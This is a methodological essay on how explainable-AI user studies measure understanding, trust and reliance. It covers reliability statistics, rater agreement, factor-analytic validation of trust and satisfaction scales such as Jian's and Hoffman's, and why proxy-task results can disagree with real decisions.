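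That 65% comes from invented numbers, but it isn't unrealistic. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this type in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that analyses that account for only one source of variation can produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases.

The explanations can also vary. LIME fits its weights to randomly altered versions of an input, so a second run on the same review may highlight different words. A language model may also give different reasons each time. If a study shows only one explanation per review, researchers can't tell whether people predicted poorly because the review was difficult or because that run happened to produce a poor explanation. They could separate these causes by generating several explanations for each review and showing them to different people.

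Hase and Bansal dealt with part of this problem. They gave everyone working with a dataset the same inputs, which made the explanation methods easier to compare but, as they acknowledge, reduced how much each extra participant added. They calculated their intervals by resampling both people and items, which is the proper method and partly explains why the intervals are wide.

Some evidence suggests that a modest sample of inputs can be enough. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers rated the answers and explanations of question-answering systems, with 25 questions each from a pool of 100. When the researchers simulated smaller samples, the correlations between people's ratings and automatic quality scores stabilized at about 20 questions. However, the 15 systems included artificial ones with perfect or random answers, which are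 easy to tell apart with 20 questions. Two explanation methods for the same classifier are likely to differ far less.

### Would people give the same ratings next month?

Researchers have several ways to estimate reliability from data, and the right one depends on what the score describes.

| Estimate | What researchers compare | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, McDonald's omega) | A person's answers to different items in one sitting | Questionnaire totals and simulation tests |
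| Stability over time (test-retest correlation) | A person's scores on two occasions | Ratings meant to reflect a lasting attitude, and scores used to predict later behaviour |
| Agreement between raters (kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, intraclass correlation) | Different people's ratings of the same explanation | Claims about the explanation, such as "these highlights are clearer" |

For a questionnaire with k items, Cronbach's alpha is:

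alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, the total score varies far more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1. Omega estimates how much of the total score's variance comes from a common factor. Unlike alpha, it doesn't assume that every item reflects that factor equally strongly.

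Alpha and omega can both be high simply because a questionnaire's statements mean nearly the same thing and so get nearly the same answers. Mood can also raise them. A participant in a good mood may rate every statement generously, and because all the answers come from one sitting, the mood counts as true score. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, report an alpha and an omega of 0.96 for their six-statement questionnaire but give no figure for stability over time.

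Few user studies of explanations ask the same people to rate the same explanations twice. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It presents an 18-statement questionnaire about a person's whole experience of a system's explanations. Thirty-five students used it to rate a chatbot that recommends courses, then rated the chatbot again four weeks later. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.76. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.57 to 0.87.

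Wijekoon and colleagues also report a higher figure, an intraclass correlation of 0.86. The Spearman-Brown formula gives this value for the average of two sittings (2 × 0.756 ÷ 1.756), but most studies have only one.

Even the correlation of 0.76 may overstate the questionnaire's reliability, because it pools students who had seen a deliberately poor version of the chatbot with students who had seen a better one. In the full pilot study, which also covered a second system, the poor versions averaged 58 points out of 90 and the better ones 71. People who simply remember that a chatbot was bad will raise the correlation, even if the questionnaire can't consistently rank people who saw the same version.

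Questionnaires on related subjects give some idea of how repeatable scores can be. A 13-item scale in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) had a retest correlation of 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two. But it measures people's own habits, which should be steadier than their opinion of an explanation they once saw.

Researchers have rarely tested whether people give the same trust ratings again. According to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), 88 of the 128 most cited articles in that field measured trust only once, which can't show whether trust is stable. Trust may change for good reasons as people gain experience, so a low retest correlation would not prove that the questionnaire is unreliable.

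Retests of simulation accuracy are even harder to find. Hase and Bansal tested ten people twice, but with new material the second time, so we can learn little about stability from their two scores. If researchers repeat the same items, people may remember their answers. Researchers can instead split each person's answers into odd and even items, correlate the two halves, and use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full test. This requires no extra participants, but it doesn't measure changes from one day to the next.

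### Do people agree on which explanations are good?

When nearly every case falls into the same category, people who always pick that category will almost always agree, so agreement needs to be corrected for chance. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people judging whether a chatbot had explicitly referred to a relationship with the user agreed 95.57% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance (and is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha), was 0.10.

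Studies of explanations that correct agreement between raters for chance often report low agreement. Two examples are *SalKG* (2021), in which people judged whether explanations of a commonsense question-answering model were useful, and *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020), in which people ranked written justifications for verdicts on factual claims.

| Study | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
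| *SalKG* | Fleiss' kappa | 0.21 (coarse explanations), 0.13 (fine explanations) |
| *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.26 (coverage), 0.18 (non-redundancy), −0.10 (non-contradiction), 0.32 (overall) |

These statistics are not strictly comparable, but all of the values are well below 0.67, a common minimum for Krippendorff's alpha.

Agreement also depends on the inputs. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) reports moderate agreement about explanations for images of sparrows and considerably lower agreement for blackbirds. An agreement score from a small set of images could easily have been higher or lower with different images, which is a good reason to report it with a confidence interval, as James (2026) advises in *Counting on Consensus*.

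Low agreement could mean that people have different but settled views of what makes a good explanation, or that they are answering carelessly or guessing. To tell these apart, researchers can ask the same people again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues did this in *Consistency is Key* (2023) for ordinary text-labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a post is offensive. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart. On average, two workers agreed on 66.7% of labels, but a worker repeated only 74.2% of their own.

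People disagreed with each other 33% of the time and with themselves 26% of the time. If everyone had shared the same views and been equally inconsistent, two people would still have disagreed about 26% of the time. Settled differences of opinion would therefore account for only about seven of the 33 percentage points. Earlier labellers had disagreed about these texts, so people are probably more consistent on typical material. Even so, some of the low agreement about explanations may come from people's inconsistency rather than differences in taste.

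Repeat ratings are rare across language research. In an archive of more than 80,000 papers, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported them, and more than half of those were about machine translation. One machine translation study, *Error Span Annotation* (2024), had people assess the same translations again after two months. The same design would work just as well for explanations.

Raters can disagree with each other even when a scale has high internal consistency. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate explanations of the form "the prediction would change if these features changed" for perceived accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Cronbach's alpha across the five ratings was 0.88, but agreement between individual raters was low. This can happen when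 each person gives an explanation similar ratings on all five questions, but some people rate it high and others rate it low.

The low agreement may be partly because the explanations barely differed, which makes them hard to rank, as with the Stroop task. All 85 came from the same method, and their average combined scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a four-point scale.

Averaging over more raters makes scores more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula, which applies to raters as well as test items, shows by how much. If a single person's rating had a reliability of 0.10, the average of three people's ratings would have a reliability of 0.25. The average of 24 ratings, about the number Liedeker and colleagues collected for each explanation, would reach 0.73. Two or three experts are too few to rank explanations when individual ratings are this noisy. A larger panel can give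 a dependable average, but when raters agree this little, the average poorly predicts what any one user will think.

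## Do trust and satisfaction questionnaires measure what their names say?

Averaging over many raters can make a trust score reliable, but the score may still measure something other than trust. A participant in the film-review study who rates the classifier 6 out of 7 may mean that it is usually right, that they liked the highlights, or that they trust computers in general. Researchers try to rule out these other meanings by writing the questionnaire carefully and then testing it on data.

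### How do researchers build and check a questionnaire?

Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, followed the usual steps to develop a 16-item scale for laypeople's trust in medical AI. They collected factors that influence trust from earlier research and looked for missing ones with an online survey and a focus group. Experts rated each draft item, and the team reworded or dropped some of them. Members of the public then explained in cognitive interviews how they understood the items and arrived at their answers. After these interviews, the team ran the full survey and tested the scale's structure, reliability and validity.

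Experts can judge whether the items cover the construct, which is called content validity. They can't see how people's answers will hang together, and for this researchers use factor analysis. It explains the correlations between many items by a few unobserved variables, called factors. In the simplest model:

rating of an item = loading × factor + error

If ratings and factors are standardised, two items that reflect the same factor should correlate at the product of their loadings. Suppose "I am confident in the classifier" and "The classifier is reliable" each have a loading of 0.9, so they correlate at 0.81. Suppose also that "The classifier is deceptive" and "The classifier is underhanded", once their ratings are reversed, each have a loading of 0.8, so they correlate at 0.64. If all four items reflect a single factor, "reliable" and the reversed "deceptive" should correlate at 0.9 ×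 0.8 = 0.72. If they correlate at only 0.45, one factor can't explain the data, but two factors that correlate at 0.625 can, because 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.45.

In exploratory factor analysis, researchers let the data suggest how many factors there are and which items belong to each. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify this in advance and check how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations. They usually judge the fit by cut-offs that Hu and Bentler proposed in 1999:

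| Index | What it measures | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (χ²) test | Whether the misfit is larger than chance would produce | p above 0.05, which good models often miss in large samples |
| RMSEA | Misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom (df): √((χ² − df) ÷ (df × (N − 1))) | Below 0.06 |
| SRMR | Typical gap between observed and predicted correlations | 0.08 or less |
| CFI | Improvement over a model in which the items are unrelated | 0.95 or more |

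A good fit shows that the items have something in common, but not that they measure trust. So researchers also compare the scores with other data. For convergent validity, the scores should correlate with measures of related constructs, and for divergent validity, they should correlate weakly with measures of different constructs. For criterion validity, they should predict an outcome that depends on the construct, or differ between situations in which the construct should differ.

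### Does the most used trust scale measure one thing?

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust scale in this field in 2000. They wrote it for automation, which rarely meant AI at the time. People rate 12 items from 1 to 7. Seven items, such as "I am confident in the system", express trust, and five, such as "The system is deceptive", express distrust. The two sets of ratings were strongly negatively correlated, so Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

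Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested this in a large preregistered study, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), published in 2025 as *To Trust or Distrust AI*. Each of 1,485 US adults watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system performed well and the other badly, in random order. The chatbot either answered basic questions correctly or claimed that the sky is brown, and the car either drove safely through a city or appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants completed two trust scales, Jian's and one by Hoffman and colleagues, along with questionnaires about situational trust and emotions.

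| Model | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian's scale, one factor, 12 items | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Jian's scale, two factors, 10 items | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.961 |
| Hoffman's trust scale, one factor, 8 items | 0.073 | 0.021 | 0.986 |

The one-factor model of Jian's scale misses every cut-off. An exploratory analysis then suggested two factors, and a few of its loadings show why (the team had reversed the distrust ratings, so all loadings are positive):

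| Item | Trust factor | Distrust factor |
|---|---|---|
| "I can trust the AI" | 0.92 | below 0.20 |
| "The AI is reliable" | 0.88 | below 0.20 |
| "The AI is deceptive" | below 0.20 | 0.75 |
| "I am wary of the AI" | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| "I am familiar with the AI" | 0.56 | below 0.20 |

Scharowski and colleagues dropped the item about being wary because it belonged to both factors, and the item about familiarity because the factors explained only a quarter of its variation. This second result is unsurprising, since people can be very familiar with a system they don't trust.

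The two-factor model fits better, but its RMSEA of 0.110 is still far above 0.06. When the team analysed each video separately, the fit was inadequate for three of the four. Even these results may overstate the fit, because the team used the same data to choose the two factors, drop the two items and measure the fit. The evidence against a single factor is good, but the evidence that the remaining ten items cleanly measure two things is much weaker.

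### What does one trust score hide?

Imagine three editors who rate the film-review classifier. For simplicity, the last column gives trust and reversed distrust equal weight.

| Editor | Trust | Distrust | Distrust reversed | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has hardly used the classifier | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Has used it but has no strong view | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trusts it on plain reviews and checks it on sarcastic ones | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

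With Jian's seven trust items and five distrust items, the scores would be 3.7, 4.0 and 4.3, which are still close together. If highlights made the first editor respond like the third, a researcher using the single score would report that the highlights had barely affected trust. Yet this change is arguably what an explanation should achieve. Scharowski and colleagues adopt the view that explanations should increase trust in AI that deserves it and distrust in AI that doesn't.

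The single score loses less information the more closely trust and distrust are related. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, the trust and distrust parts of Jian's scale correlated at −0.67, and the distrust part correlated at −0.70 with Hoffman's trust scale. People who reported more trust therefore tended to report less distrust.

However, these correlations combine all four videos. Nearly everyone trusts a chatbot less and distrusts it more after it says the sky is brown, and this alone pushes the correlation towards −1. The size of this effect can be estimated from the published averages and standard deviations. The overall covariance of trust and distrust is about −2.19, of which −1.45 comes from differences between the videos. Dividing the remaining −0.74 by the product of the typical standard deviations within a video (1.32 and 1.38) gives a within-video correlation of about −0.4.

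That estimate is rough, partly because trust in the two bad systems was close to the bottom of the scale. But it is more relevant to studies of explanations, where everyone usually sees the same AI system and only the explanations differ. In such a study, you could infer fairly little about a person's distrust from their trust rating.

### Is the second factor distrust or just negative wording?

In Jian's scale, all the trust items are worded positively and all the distrust items negatively. Someone who gives every item a 6, because they tend to agree or aren't reading carefully, will score high on both trust and distrust. An editor who trusts a system on most reviews but checks its work on sarcastic ones could get the same scores. If enough people give uniform answers, a second factor can appear in a factor analysis even if trust and distrust are opposites.

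Scharowski and colleagues found that trust was more closely related to positive emotions (0.40) than to negative ones (−0.32), and distrust more closely to negative emotions (0.46) than to positive ones (−0.14). They see this as support for trust and distrust being separate constructs. But the emotion questionnaire also consists of positive and negative words, so a general readiness to endorse negative words could produce a similar pattern.

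The item "I am wary of the AI" is better evidence against a pure wording effect, because it is negatively worded but belonged to both factors about equally. Hoffman's trust scale fits one factor well, but this doesn't help settle the question, because only one of its eight items is negatively worded and a single item can't form a factor of its own.

Researchers could test more directly whether wording or content creates the second factor by adding items such as "The AI is unreliable". This item should group with "The AI is deceptive" if wording creates the factor, and with "The AI is reliable" if content does. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine from their design whether trust has one dimension or two.

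### A second validation and a three-item version

McGrath, Lack and colleagues judged Jian's scale more favourably in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). In two studies with 270 people each, participants read about an AI system that had served the user well or badly. For example, an assistant that recommends phone plans listed either the best plans or those from paying companies first. The other systems were a self-driving car and a medical diagnosis app, and the second study replaced the medical app with an airline booking app.

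Trust scores were far higher for the good systems, with SMDs between 1.5 and 2.5. The scores also correlated with people's general tendency to trust machines, but in the first study this was consistent only for the good systems. McGrath and colleagues had also expected a correlation with the tendency to trust other people, but mostly found none. They suggest that trusting people may not carry over to trusting AI. This is plausible, but one of their planned checks still largely failed.

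Their regressions explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use a system, and trust scores contributed most. This is weaker evidence of validity than it sounds, because people rated one of the intention items, "I would follow the system's recommendation", on a seven-point scale just after rating "I can trust the system". Two such similar items would correlate strongly in almost any study. Intention ratings also don't show whether people actually follow the system's advice.

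McGrath and colleagues also found two factors and confirmed them on new data (CFI 0.96, RMSEA 0.09). They call this fit adequate to good, although the RMSEA is above the cut-off they cite. They still averaged all 12 items, because the second factor could be an artefact of the reversed items and because Cronbach's alpha was 0.94, which they take as a sign that the items measure a similar construct.

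The argument from alpha is weak, because a scale with two factors can easily have an alpha that high. Suppose the seven trust items correlate at 0.7 with one another, as do the five distrust items, but trust items correlate with reversed distrust items at only 0.4. Of the 66 pairs of items, 31 are within a group and 35 are across groups, so the average correlation is:

(31 × 0.7 + 35 × 0.4) ÷ 66 = 0.54

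If all items have equal variance, alpha is 12 × 0.54 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.54) = 0.93. Alpha would still be 0.90 if the correlation across groups were only 0.2.

The two teams' data therefore hardly conflict. Both found two factors, an imperfect fit, an ambiguous item about being wary and a weak one about familiarity. But McGrath and colleagues score the questionnaire as a single average, which Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against. A single average is good enough to show that people prefer a competent system to an incompetent one, but a study of explanations should report two scores. This requires no extra questions, and readers can still combine the scores.

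McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version for studies that need to measure trust repeatedly. Its items cover confidence in the system, its reliability and being able to trust it. They tested it on 182 people and then on another 180, half of whom used the long version. In the first of these studies, the short version separated good from bad assistants more strongly than the long one (SMD 2.1 against 1.6) and predicted intentions about as well.

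All three items come from the trust side of the scale, so the short version doesn't mix trust with distrust, but it also can't detect distrust that exists alongside trust. Its scores aren't interchangeable with the long version's, since the bad assistant averaged 2.66 on the short version and 3.45 on the long one. The team had picked the items partly because they correlated with intentions in the earlier studies, so it isn't surprising that they predicted intentions again.

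### How good are the scales made for explanations?

Hoffman and colleagues' eight-item satisfaction scale is widely used, but its original validation was weak. They asked 35 attendees at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Only three of the attendees identified as psychologists. Hoffman and colleagues summarised the answers in a ratio that runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when half the raters support an item. They cite 0.50 as the minimum acceptable value. Computer scientists averaged 0.60, but people with doctorates averaged only 0.43, even though "useful" counted as support. Many people found an item about irrelevant details confusing, and the team dropped it.

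They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, apparently calculated from these same ratings. If so, it shows that researchers who considered one item important tended to consider the others important, but it isn't evidence of how users answer. They also report an average correlation of 0.71 between items. Eight items with that correlation would normally have an alpha of about 0.95, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

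Next, eight students and junior researchers at their institute used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane prediction and phone navigation. The bad explanations, which were sparse and contained errors, averaged 30.00 points and the good ones 42.75, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Eight items on the five-point scale that later studies use add up to at most 40 points, so the raters must have used a different version or response format. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, a much stronger claim than these two small checks can support. Neither check tested whether satisfaction has one factor or several.

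Hoffman's trust scale, by contrast, did better in the larger study than in an earlier one. Its developers compiled it from older scales without testing it. Perrig and two colleagues tested it in 2023, along with Jian's scale, using an AI system that estimates property values. Scharowski and colleagues report that the team had to remove items to get a good fit, and that the system only ever behaved well. The larger study with the videos, by some of the same researchers, supported all eight items. The fit was good for each video, except that the RMSEA was high for the good chatbot.

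This makes Hoffman's trust scale the best-supported scale in this section, at least as a measure of a single dimension of trust. However, no one in the larger study saw an explanation. The scale separated the good chatbot from the bad one by an SMD of 2.3, but nearly any question about trust would do that when one chatbot gives answers as obviously wrong as "the sky is brown". Differences between two explanation methods are likely to be much smaller, and it is less clear that the scale can detect them.

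It is also unclear whether the scale separates trust from similar constructs. Scores correlated at 0.88 with situational trust, which is supposed to be related but distinct. They correlated at 0.93 with the trust part of Jian's scale, but Hoffman's scale borrows from Jian's, so the correlation partly reflects similar items. The large differences between the videos inflate both correlations.

The XEQ scale by Wijekoon and colleagues went through more development. The team collected 33 items from existing instruments, including Hoffman's satisfaction and trust scales, and wrote seven more about interaction. They cut these to 32, and then to 18 with the help of ratings from 13 experts on explainable AI. Afterward, 238 people each rated a good or a bad example of a system that explains itself.

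Exploratory analysis suggested one dominant factor, which the team called experience quality. They also divided the items by consensus into learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement, and treated a loading above 0.5 on the assigned dimension as support for this division. But they don't report RMSEA, SRMR or CFI for either structure, so readers can't tell whether four dimensions fit better than one. Eight of the 18 loadings are above 1. When each item belongs to only one factor, a standardised loading can't be that high unless the model implies a negative error variance. The loadings are therefore probably unstandardised, in which case passing the 0.5 cut-off is little evidence for the four dimensions.

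Wijekoon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from people's XEQ answers whether they had seen a good or a bad example, and it was right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They report a standardized mean difference of 1.76 between the groups, but the p-value of their t-test implies about 0.8, which agrees better with the classifier's accuracy. They didn't compare XEQ with any other scale because they knew of none that measured the same thing, so its convergent and divergent validity remain untested.

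XEQ items cover trust in the system, understanding of how it works and satisfaction with the experience. Their total can serve as a broad measure of quality, but a high total is not evidence of trust or understanding in particular. The narrower scales overlap too. Hoffman's satisfaction scale includes an item on whether the explanation helps people judge when to trust the system, and his trust scale includes one on whether the system's outputs are predictable. If a study finds that satisfied users trust a system more, part of the correlation may come from asking about the same things twice.

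Other developers have mainly tested their own scales. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) presents a questionnaire for explanation methods, which its developers checked with exploratory factor analysis, Cronbach's alpha and a comparison with quantitative metrics. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) introduces two scales meant to measure how well people understand a model's input features, and confirmatory analysis supported two factors in each. It makes sense to check that people understand the inputs before showing them feature weights, but they can understand every input and still not know how the model uses it.

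### What is wrong with single items and reworded scales?

A review by Kohn and colleagues, cited by McGrath and colleagues, identified 30 scales for aspects of trust in technology, but found that researchers most often wrote their own measures instead of using an established scale. Many of these measures had only one item.

With one item, researchers can't estimate internal consistency or run a factor analysis, and they can't tell whether an unusual answer reflects low trust or a misread question. A single item can still work well. In Scharowski and colleagues' analysis, two factors explained 90% of the variation in "I can trust the AI", so using only that item would have lost little information about trust in general. But the same factors explained only 25% of the variation in "I am familiar with the AI", and a researcher who writes one new item doesn't know which of these two it resembles.

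When researchers adapt an established scale, the evidence for the original may not apply to the new version. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the questionnaires they borrow, and say that researchers rarely retest them. Larasati and colleagues found that most studies with adapted trust questionnaires had run no validity tests or only one kind.

Some changes are probably harmless, such as Scharowski and colleagues' replacement of "system" with "AI" in Jian's items. Others can alter the construct. The first item of Hoffman's satisfaction scale, for example, changed from being about understanding the explanation to being about understanding the model. The 35 researchers had judged the wording "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works". In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), participants instead rated whether,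 based on the explanations, they understood how the trained model works. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), they rated whether they knew from the explanation how the "machine learner" works. The similarity between these two versions suggests that the change came with the final version of the scale and not from the two studies.

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* also used a German version of a trust in automation scale with one item missing. The paper gives the missing item as "The explanation provides security", but in Jian's version this item is about the system. If the researchers changed the other items in the same way, they measured trust in the explanation. An explanation that reveals that the system is unreliable can increase people's trust in the explanation while reducing their trust in the system.

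Self-written scales can also change how a finding should be read. Shymanski and colleagues found that people learning about Social Security were equally satisfied with useful and placebo explanations. The satisfaction score averaged several items, including "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations", "I enjoyed the AI agent" and another about whether working with the agent was enjoyable. The equal scores may therefore mean that people enjoyed the agent just as much when its explanations were useless, even if they noticed that the explanations were worse.

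## Do ratings, predictions and decisions agree?

A questionnaire can pass every check on its own data even if its scores are barely related to what people can do. To test that relationship, researchers have to compare the scores with another measure, such as people's results on a simulation test or their decisions.

### Which scores should agree?

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a systematic way to make this comparison. Researchers measure at least two constructs with at least two methods each, then put all the correlations in one table. For the film-review study it might look like this, with invented numbers:

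| | Rated understanding | Rated trust | Simulation accuracy | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding | (0.90) | | | |
| Rated trust | 0.35 | (0.90) | | |
| Simulation accuracy | **0.50** | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Reliance | 0.15 | **0.45** | 0.20 | (0.75) |

The values in parentheses are reliabilities, which should be the highest in the table. The bold values are correlations between two measures of the same construct. They should be well above zero and higher than the correlations between different constructs, even when the same method measures both. Rated understanding passes this test because it correlates more strongly with simulation accuracy (0.50) than with rated trust (0.35).

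Suppose instead that rated understanding correlated at 0.70 with rated trust and at 0.05 with simulation accuracy. The ratings would then mostly reflect something that all questionnaire answers share, such as a good mood or a habit of agreeing. Psychologists call this method variance. A study that uses only questionnaires can easily miss method variance because it makes the scores agree.

A group's average score should likewise change when the construct it measures changes, and not when something unrelated does. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people completed a trust questionnaire about a system with and without explanations. Their overall scores rose with the explanations, and so did their scores for a general propensity to trust. That propensity should be a fairly lasting trait, so it is odd that explanations of one system raised its score. A good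 impression of the system may have influenced people's answers to questions about something else.

### Two explanations, two rankings

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the same type of explanation would work best in a simulation test and in a real decision. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half the meals, it explained its judgement with four photographs of meals it considered similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The explanations sometimes showed its mistakes, as when it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

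In the first experiment, participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task, because it stands in for the task the system is meant to support. They recruited 200 people online and kept 183.

In the second experiment, participants made their own decisions about the fat content. Of 113 recruits, 102 remained. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendations without explanations (the AI-only condition) and 65 saw them with both types of explanation.

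| Outcome | Predicting the AI: similar meals | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: similar meals | Own decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | **3.55** | 3.40 | 3.44 | **3.68** |
| Trusted this AI more | **58%** | 42% | 35% | **65%** |
| Preferred this AI | **62%** | 38% | 37% | **63%** |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | not reported | not reported | 78% | 81% |
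| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | **63%** | 48% |

Bold marks the higher value where the difference is statistically significant, although the preference difference in the second experiment is borderline (p = 0.05). People who predicted the AI's decision trusted and preferred the AI more when its explanations showed similar meals. People who made the decision themselves favoured explanations that listed ingredients, but they caught the AI's mistakes more often when shown similar meals.

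The first experiment alone would have shown equal accuracy (64% with either explanation) and a preference for the explanation that showed similar meals. Those results would have poorly predicted which system people liked when they used it, and would not have shown that the explanations differed in how well they exposed mistakes.

The differences in rated trust are small (0.15 and 0.24 points on a single question), but they are significant in opposite directions, which is hard to attribute to chance. Buçinca and colleagues also report that near-identical repetitions of both experiments gave the same main results.

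Their finding that explanations improved decisions is less secure. People were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% of the time in the AI-only condition. The degrees of freedom show that the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as if each had come from a different person. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so the reported p-value of 0.02 is probably too small, especially as the AI-only condition had just 19 people. The comparison of the two explanation types doesn't have this problem.

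Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the rankings reversed because the two tasks require different amounts of effort. People predicting the AI's decision have to study its explanation, and they rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. People who only have to decide about the meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and a detailed list may make the AI look competent.

This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Only the first group knew the true fat content, and only the second saw the AI's recommendation. A third study offers some support for the effort account. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations. But an eight-to-three split could easily be chance, and these participants were mostly graduate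 students rather than online workers.

### Is following advice the same as trusting it?

The example table for the film-review study treats reliance as a second measure of trust, but many researchers would object. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. It defines reliance as behaviour that follows from the system's advice. The paper describes two experiments that set out to measure trust. In one, explanations increased how often people followed the AI's predictions. In the other, explanations made no difference to people's answers on a questionnaire. These results look contradictory only because both teams called what they measured "trust".

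For numerical judgements, researchers can measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first values a house at $300,000, sees the AI's estimate of $400,000 and settles on $350,000, their weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An editor may trust the film-review classifier and still overrule it because she has seen the film, while a colleague who distrusts it may accept its labels because he has 300 reviews to sort before lunch. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

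High reliance is not necessarily good either. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) defines appropriate reliance as following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. We can roughly calculate this for the meal experiment because each question had only two answers, so a person who was wrong when the AI was wrong must have agreed with it.

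| Explanation | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference (points) | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meals | 78% | 37% | 41 | 68% |
| Ingredients | 81% | 52% | 29 | 74% |

People gave the AI higher trust ratings with ingredient lists and also agreed with it more often, but their ability to tell good advice from bad did not improve.

This makes the experiment weaker evidence against trust ratings than its title suggests. The ratings poorly predicted which explanation helped people notice mistakes, but they may still have measured trust accurately, because trust is different from the ability to notice mistakes.

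Which explanation leads to more accurate decisions can depend on how often the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same for both explanations, because people did slightly better with ingredient lists when the AI was right and much better with similar meals when it was wrong. If accuracy in each case stayed the same, ingredient lists would lead to more correct decisions with an AI that erred less than about one time in six. The advantage of ingredient lists when the AI was right was not statistically significant, so the exact threshold means little. A study with many AI errors will tend to favour explanations that help people notice them.

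Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, measured several kinds of behaviour in one experiment. They assigned 236 people to see an AI's house price predictions with no explanation, with feature weights, or with one of two kinds of counterfactual explanation. One gave a single set of changes to the house that would alter the prediction, and the other gave ranges of values. Participants first estimated true prices with the AI's prediction in view. Next they estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction without help. Finally, they chose whether to price each house themselves or let the AI do it.

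People who saw ranges made better estimates in the first part than people who saw no explanation, and they chose the AI more often in the last part. Röber and colleagues conclude from the first part that ranges improve understanding of the model. But people generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI, so an explanation that only persuaded them to move closer to the AI's price would also have improved their estimates. The second part tested understanding more directly by asking people to predict the AI, and no group was significantly better at this.

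### Can people tell which explanations help them?

In Hase and Bansal's simulation tests, participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" If people can judge this, they should make better predictions after seeing explanations that they rate highly.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings and predictions agree. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% interval). For the income records, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3. People also gave high ratings to the composite method, which combined all the other explanations, although it did not clearly improve their predictions.

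These intervals are too wide to show that ratings are useless. At the upper end, predictions would be roughly 15 points more accurate with a rating of 6 than with a rating of 3, which would make ratings a helpful guide. At the lower end, higher ratings would be associated with worse predictions. Hase and Bansal rightly say they have not shown that there is no association.

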